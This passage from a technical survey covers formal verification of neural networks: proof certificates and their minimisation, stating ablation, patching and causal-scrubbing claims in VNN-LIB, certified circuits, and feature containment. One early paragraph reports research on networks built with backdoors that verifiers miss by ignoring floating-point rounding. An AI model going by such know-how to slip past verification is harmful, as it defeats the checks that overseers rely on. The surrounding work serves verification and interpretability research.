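Gokavarapu's checker rejects this because the left-hand side isn't zero. A checker that uses bounds on the variables, as Marabou's does, can still accept it. Since h2 and z are at most 1, the left-hand side is at least −0.0015, which contradicts the inequality. The multipliers may come from floating-point arithmetic as long as the checker's own arithmetic is exact and the contradiction is larger than the error.

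### What an exact proof leaves open

Even a correct proof over the real numbers may not hold for the network as it runs, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard built an algorithm that finds floating-point counterexamples to claims verifiers had proved over the real numbers. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

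A proof about floating-point behaviour would have to specify the order of operations, because rounding makes the sum depend on it. On the input x1 = 2^−30, x2 = 0, the 32-bit g-network outputs 0 if the computer adds 2·g1 and g2 before subtracting 1. If it computes g2 − 1 first, the output is 2^−29, twice the correct value. The ONNX format does not specify the order, and parallel hardware can change it from run to run.

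Exact checking is still useful because it eliminates errors made by the verifier, which may have done millions of operations, and leaves only the rounding errors of a single run of the network. A user can bound those errors separately and prove the claim with enough margin to cover them. If a proof shows that y ≤ 0.99 over the real numbers and rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, then y ≤ 1 holds on the machine.

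### Making proofs smaller

Marabou stores lemmas as it learns them, before anyone knows whether the proof will need them. In 2025, Isac and colleagues published a minimisation method that removes the unnecessary ones in two steps.

The certificate at a leaf uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. In the first step, the program looks up which lemmas supplied those bounds, then which lemmas those depend on, and so on. It deletes any lemma that it never reaches.

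The second step uses slack. A leaf is valid if its weighted sum can't reach 0, and the largest possible value is often well below that. In one of their examples it is −2, and one of the lemmas accounts for 1 of those 2 units. If the program replaces that lemma's bound with the weaker original one, the largest value becomes −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The program tries the lemmas with the smallest contributions first. (The published pseudocode also removes a lemma if the value then becomes exactly 0. At a leaf, this would destroy the contradiction, and a checker would have to reject the proof.)

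A variant of the second step starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of them may make many others unnecessary. On most benchmarks, it performed about as well as the original step.

Across six benchmarks, the best method reduced proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, but verification usually took 7–20% longer. The paper's conclusion describes the effect of the first step as "an order of magnitude", but its best result, on ACAS Xu, is a factor of five. The table gives averages with both steps applied, for the four benchmarks with smaller networks.

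| Benchmark | Hidden units | Proof vectors before | After | Checking before (s) | After (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Wine classification | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.67 | 1.89 |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.89 | 0.96 |
| Control certificates | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.77 | 2.62 |

The number of hidden units does not reliably predict the number of proof vectors. The digit classifier in CORA has 1,750 units, but its proofs averaged about 49,000 vectors before minimisation, fewer than the wine classifier's. The digit queries cover only small regions around individual images, where bounds can determine the behaviour of many units without a split. The averages also exclude queries that timed out, which would probably have had the longest proofs.

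It is unclear exactly what the checking times include. Isac and colleagues explain some of them by how long individual lemmas take to check, but they also list support for checking the proofs of lemmas as future work. The percentages may therefore change with a checker that also checks those proofs.

The evaluation included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well. The largest network had 1,750 hidden units, so minimisation has made proofs easier to check for small networks but has not yet made them practical for large ones.

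### Other ways to organise a proof

Researchers who work on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a true/false formula can be true, have dealt with large proofs for longer. Their experience suggests that a proof should contain enough detail to spare the checker any searching. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

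The proof that the clauses can't all be true has two steps. The first step derives x, and its hint is "1, 2" because if x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, which would make clause 2 false. The second step derives a contradiction, and its hint lists the new fact x and clauses 3 and 4. Proofs in the older DRAT format leave out the hints, so the checker has to search for the clauses itself. The newer LRAT format includes them, which makes the checker simple enough to verify formally. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that with the solver CaDiCaL, checking an LRAT proof has become faster than solving the formula.

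Farkas multipliers serve the same purpose as these hints. A neural network verifier could save memory by storing only the tree of case splits and leaving the checker to find the multipliers. But the checker would then have to contain a linear-programming solver, which would make it much harder to prove correct.

Proofs can also reuse work from one branch in another. Gokavarapu's *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proof rules for this. If a certificate shows that a combination of on and off units is impossible, the verifier can record this as a clause and skip other branches with the same combination. A "merge" rule turns bounds that hold in every branch below a split into a bound that holds above it. In the running example, if y ≤ 1 holds both where h1 is on and where it is off, it becomes a lemma for the whole square. The paper outlines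 experiments on VNN-COMP benchmarks but gives no evidence yet of how much work these rules save.

Proof length depends mostly on the number of case splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Abstraction reduces that number by replacing the network with a simpler one. Suppose a network contains the units ReLU(0.98·x) and ReLU(1.01·x), where x is never negative, and each has an outgoing weight of 1/2. A single unit ReLU(1.01·x) with an outgoing weight of 1 always contributes at least as much as the two together, so any upper bound on the simpler network's output also holds for the original.

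The certificate then needs a proof of the claim for the simpler network and a proof that the simpler network's output is never lower than the original's. In this example, the second proof only requires comparing a few weights. But if the simpler network violates the claim, the original may still satisfy it, so the verifier has to try again with a less drastic simplification.

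## What must a language contain to state ablation and patching claims?

Ablation and patching claims are about what a network would output if someone changed one of its hidden values. A language that can only read hidden values, such as VNN-LIB 2.0, cannot state these claims directly.

The language still needs a construct for overwriting a unit's value. Let h_u(x) be the value of unit u on input x. Let f(x; u ← v) be the output from running the network on x, replacing the value of u with v, and computing all later units from the changed value. In the running example, f(x; h2 ← v) = h1(x) + v.

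### Where the replacement value comes from

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a long post by an AI safety research group, distinguishes three kinds of ablation:

- Zero ablation computes f(x; u ← 0).
- Mean ablation computes f(x; u ← m), where m is the average of h_u over a dataset or distribution D.
- Resampling ablation computes f(x; u ← h_u(x′)), where x′ is a random input from D.

Activation patching computes f(b; u ← h_u(s)) for a chosen base b and source s. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the original prompt, one on a changed prompt that lacks the signal of interest, and one on either prompt with a single component's activation taken from the run on the other. Putting the changed value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the original value into the changed run tests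 whether it is sufficient. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the same operation an "interchange intervention" and treats it as part of a general theory of when a simple causal model describes a network.

Redwood Research argues for resampling over the other two kinds of ablation. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task, but later layers may depend on the activation having a typical size. If a unit's value is always close to 5, the unit carries no information, yet setting it to zero could break the model. Replacing the activation with its value on another randomly chosen input keeps the typical size and removes only the connection with the current input.

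The choice of replacement value determines the error. If the circuit is h1 and the inputs are restricted to the part of the unit square where x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = h1, so replacing h2 with v causes an error of exactly |v|.

| Replacement for h2 | Where it comes from | Error when x1 ≥ x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | – | 0 |
| Mean of h2 | Uniform square | 1/6 |
| Mean of h2 | Inputs with x1 ≥ x2 | 0 |
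| Value of h2 on the mean input | Uniform square | 0 |
| Patch | Any source in the square | Up to 1, and 1/6 on average |
| Patch | Any source with x1 ≥ x2 | 0 |

The mean of h2 over the square is 1/6 because y averages 1/3 and the two units contribute equally to it. The fourth row uses the definition from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), where "mean ablation" means running the unimportant units on the average input instead of averaging their values. The average input here is (1/2, 1/2), where h2 is 0, so two common meanings of "mean ablation" give different values even on a network with two hidden units.

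The claim "h1 is the circuit for x1 ≥ x2" therefore has no truth value until it specifies the replacement and, unless the replacement is a fixed number, the domain or distribution it comes from. The choice of replacement matters in large models too. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that choosing between zero, mean and resampling ablation can change which circuit researchers recover for the same model and task.

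Some claims fail whatever constant is chosen. In the network with units g1 and g2, suppose we keep g1 and replace g2 with a constant v. When x1 ≥ x2, the output becomes 2z + v − 1 instead of z, so the error is |z + v − 1|. No single v makes this zero for every z.

### Average error or worst error?

A claim about a circuit also needs a measure of error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the average unexplained effect. If U is the set of units that someone claims are unimportant, and d measures the difference between two outputs, it is

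AUE = E[ d( f(b), f(b; U ← h_U(s)) ) ]

where the average is over pairs of a base b and a source s. The strictest claim would be that the error is zero for every pair. They found this too strict for modern networks, because it holds only on a very restricted domain or for a circuit that includes nearly everything. They also suggest using the maximum error when rare failures matter.

VNN-LIB cannot express averages, but it can bound the maximum error by stating that the error is at most δ for every base and every source in the given domains. A proof of this also bounds the average. A small average error does not guarantee a small maximum, since patching h2 from anywhere in the square gives an average error of 1/6 and a maximum of 1. Most published circuits are reported with average errors on a sample, so a worst-case proof would prove more than their discoverers claimed, and many of those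 circuits would presumably fail a worst-case check.

### Patching a single path

Overwriting a unit changes its effect on everything downstream. Researchers sometimes make narrower claims, such as that an early layer affects the output directly but not through a later layer. Path patching tests such claims. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it in a study of GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized it to any set of paths.

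Their example is a network with two layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path from input to output. If every occurrence gets its own variable, the result is

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

To test the claim that f0 doesn't matter to f1, one sets x3 to the source and the other three variables to the base. Suppose f0(x) = 2x, f1 is ReLU, the base is 1 and the source is 0. The unpatched output is 6. Patching only the path through f0 into f1 gives 4, while overwriting f0's output everywhere it is used gives 2.

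The number of paths doubles with each layer that has a skip connection. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers (12 attention and 12 feed-forward), so it has about 17 million paths, even without splitting attention into separate heads. A particular claim usually needs far fewer runs, because many paths share computations. To measure the direct effect of one attention head on a later component, *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the head its value from the second prompt and freezes the other heads at their original values. It records the later component's resulting value and uses it in a final run on the original prompt.

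Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Induction is the behaviour in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. They first tested a standard explanation in which three kinds of path matter. It scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than claiming that the two induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. Adding paths through the first layer that carry information from the same token raised the score to 48.6%. The average error per token fell from about 0.50 to 0.36, but the improved explanation was still far from exact.

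Path patching requires a language that lets users overwrite connections as well as units. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters in 75 circuits for a copying task, which they extracted from five Pythia open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A common test keeps every outgoing connection from any component where one of the circuit's connections starts. This overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's selected connections. A claim that lists only components can therefore be much weaker than the accompanying circuit diagram suggests.

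### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what a component represents, as well as whether it matters. The hypothesis consists of the network's graph G, a simpler graph I that interprets it, and a map c from the nodes of I to nodes of G. For a node m of I, let m(x) be its value when someone evaluates I on x. The procedure scrub(n, x) returns an activation for the network node c(n):

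1. If c(n) is the input node, return x.
2. For each parent of c(n) that corresponds to a parent m of n, draw a random input x′ from D with m(x′) = m(x), and use scrub(m, x′).
3. For all other parents of c(n), draw one random input from D and use their values on it.
4. Apply the network's own function at c(n) to these values.

The test compares the average of scrub(output, x) over D with the average of the original behaviour.

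Suppose someone claims that, when x1 ≥ x2, h1 represents the difference x1 − x2 and h2 doesn't matter. Every permitted replacement leaves the output unchanged, since inputs with the same difference have the same h1. The claim that h1 represents only whether the difference is at least 1/2 is too coarse. Under that claim, (0.9, 0.3) and (1, 0) count as equivalent, but replacing the first input's h1 with the second's changes the output from 0.6 to 1.

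Comparing averages can hide such errors. Suppose someone wrongly claims that h2 doesn't matter anywhere on the square. Scrubbing replaces h2 with its value on a random input, so the average output is still 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, even though the absolute change in output averages 7/30. If the behaviour under study is instead the squared error of y as an estimate of |x1 − x2|, its average rises from 0 to 1/9 under scrubbing, which exposes the false claim. Redwood Research's setup lets the behaviour include a loss like this one, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a lower loss on some inputs can still cancel a higher loss on others.

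Redwood Research also acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. The result depends only on which inputs the interpretation treats as equivalent, so "h1 represents x1 − x2" and "h1 represents 2(x1 − x2)" always get the same result.

### The constructs each operation needs

| Operation | What it overwrites | Reads hidden values? | Runs that supply values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
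| Zero ablation | A unit | No | 1 | None |
| Mean ablation | A unit | Yes | 1, plus those behind the mean | To obtain the replacement |
| Resampling ablation | A unit | Yes | 2 | Over random sources |
| Activation patching | A unit | Yes | 2 | None for a single pair |
| Path patching | A connection | Yes | Up to one per path | Over pairs of inputs |
| Causal scrubbing | A connection | Yes, in the network and the interpretation | Many | Over all the random choices |

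Each claim about an average over random inputs can be turned into a worst-case claim by replacing "on average" with "for every". For causal scrubbing, the worst-case claim would be "for all inputs that are equivalent under the interpretation, swapping these activations changes the output by at most δ". To state such a claim, a language needs several copies of the network and equations between the interpretation's values, but no probabilities.

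### An intervened network is another network

For a fixed circuit, overwriting adds no expressive power to a language that can already compare networks. Replacing a unit with a constant v is equivalent to deleting it and adding w·v to the bias of every unit it feeds, where w is the weight of the connection. For example, replacing h2 with 1/6 gives the network y′ = h1 + 1/6. The claim that this replacement changes the output by at most δ is then a claim about two networks with the same input.

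Patching works the same way, except that the new network has inputs for both the base and the source. In the running example it is

F(b, s) = ReLU(b1 − b2) + ReLU(s2 − s1)

This is a ReLU network with four inputs. Using a fixed number of copies of the network doesn't raise the complexity class, so patching a fixed set of units doesn't either.

In mean ablation, the verifier treats the mean as an ordinary constant. If that constant is 1/6, a proof would establish a result about the number 1/6, and readers would have to trust that 1/6 is the mean.

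### Writing the patching claim in VNN-LIB 2.0

In VNN-LIB 2.0, users can get the effect of overwriting by cutting the model. The following construction is derived here from the semantics that Roy and colleagues published, and is not part of the standard.

Someone first saves the part of the network after the hidden layer as a separate ONNX file, here called `tail`. Its inputs are the two hidden activations and its output is their sum. The query then declares two copies of the full network, one for the base and one for the source, and connects them to the tail with equations:

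```
(declare-network base
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-hidden HB real [2] "hidden")
  (declare-output YB real [1]))

(declare-network source
  (equal-to base)
  (declare-input S real [2])
  (declare-hidden HS real [2] "hidden")
  (declare-output YS real [1]))

(declare-network tail
  (declare-input T real [2])
  (declare-output YT real [1]))

(assert (>= B[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= B[0] 1.0))
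(assert (>= B[0] B[1]))

(assert (>= S[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= S[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= S[0] S[1]))

(assert (== T[0] HB[0]))
(assert (== T[1] HS[1]))
(assert (!= YT[0] YB[0]))
```

The equations for T take h1 from the base and h2 from the source, so they fix T once B and S are chosen. Only the inputs are free in a query. The query is therefore whether any base and source with x1 ≥ x2 make the patched output differ from the base's output. It is UNSAT, so the claim holds. If the source may lie anywhere in the square, the query is SAT. In one counterexample, patching the base (0.5, 0.5) from the source (0, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1.

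The same tail can express ablation. Replacing the second equation with `(== T[1] 0.0)` sets h2 to zero, and the source network is no longer needed. This works where asserting `(== H[1] 0.0)` did not, because T is an input of the tail and nothing else determines its value. For mean ablation, h2 must equal 1/6, which has no finite decimal expansion, so the equation `(== (* 6.0 T[1]) 1.0)` is used to set it exactly.

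The query in this construction contains two full copies of the network plus a partial one, so it may have almost three times as many ReLU units as the network. The tail must receive every value that crosses the cut, including those carried by skip connections. If the circuit leaves out units in several layers, the user needs a separate piece of the network after each of those layers. Verifiers designed for inputs with fixed numerical ranges may also handle T badly, since T's range depends on the other networks.

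The query doesn't guarantee that the tail is the end of the deployed network. The base and source are the deployed file but the tail isn't, and no keyword declares that one network is part of another, so Roy and colleagues' objection to merged models applies to the tail. A user could check the tail by setting T to both hidden values of the base and proving that YT equals YB, but this covers only activations that some input produces, and patching creates new combinations. For example, a faulty tail that computes max(h1, h2) would pass because, without patching, one of the two units is always zero. On a patched pair such as h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.7, it would output 0.7 instead of 1.2.

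### Siamese encodings

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) solves the same problem by building a single larger network, called a siamese encoding, and uses it to certify two properties of circuits. In both definitions, C is the circuit, δ is the permitted error, and the network overwrites every component outside C.

A circuit C is input-robust on a domain Z, for a fixed replacement α, if its output differs from the full network's by at most δ on every input z in Z. The domain is a union of small regions around chosen examples. The encoding of this property places the full network and a copy of it side by side with a shared input, and fixes everything outside the circuit to α in the copy. A verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

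A circuit C is patching-robust if, for each reference input x, its output on x stays within δ of the full network's output on x, no matter which single source input in Z supplies all the activations outside C. The encoding has separate inputs for the circuit and the source, and extra wiring copies activations from the source branch to the circuit branch. The reference input stays fixed, apart from a range of 0.00001 that the verifier needs for numerical stability, so the full network's output on it can be computed in advance. With a third branch, one query can check both properties while the reference input and the source input each vary over a region.

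In the running example, the circuit consisting of h1 is input-robust for x1 ≥ x2 with δ = 0 if α is zero, but only with δ ≥ 1/6 if α is the mean over the square. It is patching-robust with δ = 0 for sources where x1 ≥ x2.

Patching-robustness over a small region is a weak property by itself. If the region contained only x, patching would replace every activation with its own value, and even an empty circuit would pass. Suppose someone wrongly chooses h2 as the circuit at (0.8, 0.3) and takes sources within 0.01 of that point in each coordinate. Patching then changes h1 by at most 0.02, so the wrong circuit is patching-robust with δ = 0.02, although h1 produces the entire output. Zero ablation of h1 would expose the mistake by causing an error of 0.5. Hadad and colleagues saw an extreme case when they required both properties at once: one search returned an empty circuit, which they excluded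 from their results.

Siamese encodings can also be hard to verify. If the example network is joined to an exact copy of itself, with a shared input anywhere in the square, the two outputs are always equal. But at z = 0, the triangle relaxations allow h1 = h2 = 1/2 in one copy and h1 = h2 = 0 in the other, so the tightest bound they give on the difference between the outputs is 1. Unless the verifier detects that the two parts are copies, it has to split cases to prove that their outputs are equal.

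### Certified circuits in four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested both properties on networks for four image datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images, from which a network predicts a number used to steer an aircraft). The circuits are made up of single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. A filter computes the same function at many positions in an image, so the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network produce 6,144 values per image.

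The search starts with the full network and tries removing components one by one, leaving each one out if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In the ordinary version, the circuit passes if its error is small enough on three images of the same class (or, for TaxiNet, three images on which the network is accurate). In the certified version, the verifier α,β-CROWN must prove that the error stays small for every input in a region around each image. On the classification datasets, "error" is the change in the score of the correct class.

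The first experiment concerned input-robustness with zero ablation. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset, or 129 for GTSRB. (The paper variously gives 31 and 34 units for the MNIST network, but its layer sizes add up to 34.)

| Dataset | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time (s) | Certified: size | Certified: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
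| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

All certified circuits were robust because the search required it. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. On MNIST, they contained nearly all the units of the sampled circuits plus about four others, so the sampled circuits were mostly incomplete rather than wrong.

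On CIFAR-10, certification took roughly 41 seconds per filter, about 13,000 times as long as sampling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, which tested only the three unperturbed images. Also testing a few thousand perturbed copies, or actively searching for ones that fail, would probably have found many of the failures with much less computation than certification, but it would not have produced a guarantee.

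The size of the regions strongly affects both robustness and circuit size. On MNIST, when each pixel could change by at most 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits were robust and the certified circuits averaged 14.5 of 34 units. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust and the certified ones averaged 28.8 units. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average certified circuit to 7.9 of 8 filters. Some of this growth may reflect the limits of the verifier. Case splitting was limited to 45 seconds per query, and a search that removes a component only after a proof keeps any component whose query times out.

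In the second experiment, two ordinary searches used zero and mean ablation, and the certified search required patching-robustness. Hadad and colleagues then tested all the circuits for patching-robustness. The last column gives the share of cases they left out because the test of an ordinary circuit timed out.

| Dataset | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time (s) | Left out |
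|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 | 31% |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 | 12% |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 | 2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain because of the missing cases. Depending on how those would have turned out, between 32% and 63% of the zero-ablation circuits were robust. The circuits in that row contain about nine tenths of the filters, probably because the permitted error was only 0.1, compared with 2 in the first experiment.

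On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, and the gap was larger with a source radius of 0.005, at 11.3 units against 19.9 for zero ablation. Sources this close to the reference image produce activations close to the original ones, so patching with them disturbs the network less than setting the activations to zero. These circuits show that small changes in the other units don't matter near a particular image, but not that those units carry no information about which digit the image shows. Interpretability researchers usually test for that information by patching from a different kind of input.

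α,β-CROWN produces no certificates, so the guarantees depend on trusting it. Making them checkable would require only a proof about the final circuit for each region. The search would not have to be repeated, because how the circuit was found doesn't affect whether the guarantees hold.

### Language models

The four networks are tiny by current standards, and none is a transformer. Hadad and colleagues say transformers are still a major challenge for verification. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still describes their approach as limited to small models because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers.

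Language models pose another obstacle besides size. A small region around an image contains other plausible images, but a language model's inputs are sequences of tokens, and a small region around a token's numerical representation usually contains no other token. A proof over such a region would mostly cover inputs the model never receives. Most patching experiments on language models instead take both the base and the source from a list of prompts.

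A worst-case patching claim about a finite list of prompts doesn't need a verifier, because we can run every pair of prompts. With 1,000 prompts this takes a million patched runs, which is feasible for a small language model. The result holds for the arithmetic that the computer used, but covers only the prompts on the list. The number of runs grows quickly if different parts of the network can take their values from different prompts, as in causal scrubbing. With ten such parts and 1,000 prompts, there are up to 10^33 combinations.

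## How can the containment of one feature in another be stated and checked?

"Feature containment" has no settled definition. People use the phrase for at least three claims, and proving one does not establish the others:

- Regions: wherever feature A is active on a domain, feature B is active too.
- Effects: a component, or an intervention on it, cannot activate a given feature, or changes nothing outside a stated subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin).
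- Span: the direction that represents a feature is a weighted sum of given weight vectors.

In the formulas below, a(x) and b(x) are the measured values of the two features, and s and t are the thresholds at which they count as active. D is the domain, and V is the set of values that may replace the activation of component u. The vector r(x) holds the activations of a later layer, and the rows of Q span the orthogonal complement of the stated subspace. The columns of W are the given weight vectors, and d is the feature's direction.

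| Claim | Formula | Constructs | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | For all x in D: if a(x) ≥ s, then b(x) ≥ t | Hidden values | Query about one run |
| Effects on a feature | For all x in D and v in V: b(x; u ← v) < t | Hidden values, overwriting | Query about one edited run |
| Effects outside a subspace | For all x in D and v in V: Q·(r(x; u ← v) − r(x)) = 0 | Hidden values, overwriting, two runs | Query about two runs |
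| Span | For some c: W·c = d | Weights | Linear algebra |

### One region inside another

In the running example, let A be "h1 is at least 1/2" and B be "y is at least 1/2". To check that A lies inside B on the whole square, a user of VNN-LIB 2.0 asserts a violation, `(>= H[0] 0.5)` and `(< Y[0] 0.5)`. The answer is UNSAT. Since y = h1 + h2 and h2 is never negative, y is at least h1, so the proof needs no case split.

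The converse is false, because at (0, 1) y is 1 but h1 is 0. On the half of the square where x1 ≥ x2, h2 is zero and y equals h1, so the two regions coincide. Proving that they coincide takes two queries, one for each direction of containment.

A containment claim has to include its thresholds because its truth depends on them. For s and t between 0 and 1, "h1 ≥ s implies y ≥ t" is true exactly when s is at least t. If s is 2, the claim is true for every t, but only because h1 never reaches 2. A containment proof should therefore come with an input on which A is active. Finding one takes one more query.

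### What a component can affect

People who want to use interpretability for debugging ask for guarantees such as "this circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on this domain". Whether such a guarantee holds depends heavily on V. Suppose x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 1/4, and an intervention may replace h2 with any value from 0 to 1/5. Then y is at most 0.45, so the intervention can't activate "y ≥ 1/2". If the replacement may be as large as 1, the intervention can activate it. The query uses the same separate tail as a patching query, with the replacement value as a free input.

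For the subspace version, we add a layer to the example with two values, r1 = h1 + h2 and r2 = h1 − h2. Replacing h2 with v changes (r1, r2) by (v − h2)·(1, −1), so the change always lies on the line spanned by (1, −1), and r1 + r2 stays the same. This needs no verifier, because the layer is linear and (1, −1) is the list of weights out of h2.

This stops working after the next ReLU. If h1 is 0 and h2 goes from 0 to 1, (r1, r2) goes from (0, 0) to (1, −1), but after a ReLU it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is off the line. From there on, a query has to compare the two runs, and the exact equation usually has to be replaced by a bound on how far the change may leave the subspace.

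### Directions in the span of weights

Gaussian elimination decides in polynomial time whether W·c = d has a solution, without considering any network inputs. VNN-LIB has no names for weights, so this check happens outside the verifier.

A span claim is trivially true if W has as many independent columns as the layer has dimensions, because every direction is then in the span. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 units that write into a space of 768 dimensions, so the claim is probably true of every direction. An attention head writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so the claim can be false there.

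An exact test of whether d lies in the span will nearly always fail, since trained weights don't line up exactly. A more useful measure is the share of d's squared length that lies inside the span. For a random direction in 768 dimensions and a 64-dimensional span, that share averages 64/768, or about 8%, so a share of 10% is no evidence that the head writes the feature.

Even exact containment shows only that the component could write in that direction. It may not do so on any input in the domain, and other components may cancel what it writes.

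### Probes and autoencoders inside a claim

Often no single unit represents the feature of interest, so researchers train a small model to read it from a hidden layer. A probe is usually a linear function w·r + b of the layer's activation vector r, trained on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to approximate r as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a weight for each direction, called a latent, as ReLU(w·r + b), and its decoder adds up the weighted directions.

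Both enter the claim language as a further small network attached to the hidden layer. Roy and colleagues mention encodings and attention as reasons for giving queries access to hidden values, and the same construct serves here. A linear probe doesn't even need a second file, because its weights are constants that a user can write into an assertion, such as `(>= (+ (* 0.9 H[0]) H[1]) 0.5)`. An ordinary latent is just as easy to read, since ReLU(w·r + b) is positive exactly when w·r + b is. (Some autoencoders keep only the k largest latents. Whether one of those is active depends on all the others, so the query has to contain the whole encoder.)

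A query about whether one latent contains another must include the network and the domain as well as the autoencoder. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and one such half-space lies inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. If two latents have different directions, containment can hold only because the network never produces the activations that would violate it on that domain.

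A small error in a probe can change whether a containment claim holds, even when the network stays the same. Suppose a probe for "the two inputs are far apart" learned p = 0.9·h1 + h2 instead of the exact h1 + h2, with a threshold of 1/2. The claim "h1 ≥ 1/2 implies p ≥ 1/2" is then false, because h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 give p = 0.45. Raising the threshold on h1 to 5/9 makes the claim true again.

Reconstruction error matters when a proof runs the rest of the network on the autoencoder's approximation instead of the real activations. If the autoencoder returns 0.9·h1 for h1 and reproduces h2 exactly, the approximate output is also 0.9·h1 + h2. This output never exceeds 1 on the square, but the real output is higher by 0.1·h1, so the proof only gives y ≤ 1.1. Applying a result to the real network requires a proven bound on the error over the whole domain, which takes a separate query. An average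 error on a test set isn't enough. Claims about latents alone avoid this problem because the encoder is applied to the real activations.

Each proof is about the measured quantity. It shows that p exceeds 1/2, but whether p matches what people mean by "far apart" has to be tested empirically.

### Activation patterns as preconditions

Most work on specifying networks through their internals concerns the region claim. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) looks for patterns of on and off units that imply a given output. A pattern fixes some units of a layer as on and others as off, and leaves the rest free. If every input that follows the pattern produces that output, the pattern's region lies inside the output's region.

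To find candidates, they record which units are on for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from those records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate, which a verifier then tries to prove. If the proof fails, they specify the on/off states of more units and try again. For one ACAS Xu network with 50 units per layer, learning took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern in the fifth layer, for the advisory "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, and they proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes.

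Chaining containments sometimes saves time. To prove that all inputs in a region A get "clear of conflict", Gopinath and colleagues proved that A lies inside the pattern's region and that the pattern's region lies inside the advisory's. The two proofs took seven minutes in total, while the direct proof took 31. But they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the pattern was no longer a compact description of what the network detects. For two other properties, the pattern covered only part of A (in one case, 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs), and they had to prove the remainder piece by piece.

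Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use patterns across all layers as specifications for a whole class of inputs. A unit joins the pattern for a digit if it is in the same state for at least a share δ of the training images of that digit. A pattern is useful if it covers most images of the digit but no input that the network classifies differently. Adding up their results for the ten digits of MNIST, with 10,000 test images, shows the tradeoff:

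| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, and an image has to match all of them at once. At δ = 0.99, each unit in the pattern matches on 99% of the training images, but only 78% of test images match the whole pattern.

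With that setting, Marabou proved that every input following the pattern for 1 is classified as 1, however far it is from any training image. The 84% coverage that Geng and colleagues report for MNIST is for the digit 1 alone. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits. This is also a containment claim, because it means that each pattern's region is contained in the complement of every other pattern's region. At δ = 1, every pair of patterns had at least one input that followed both.

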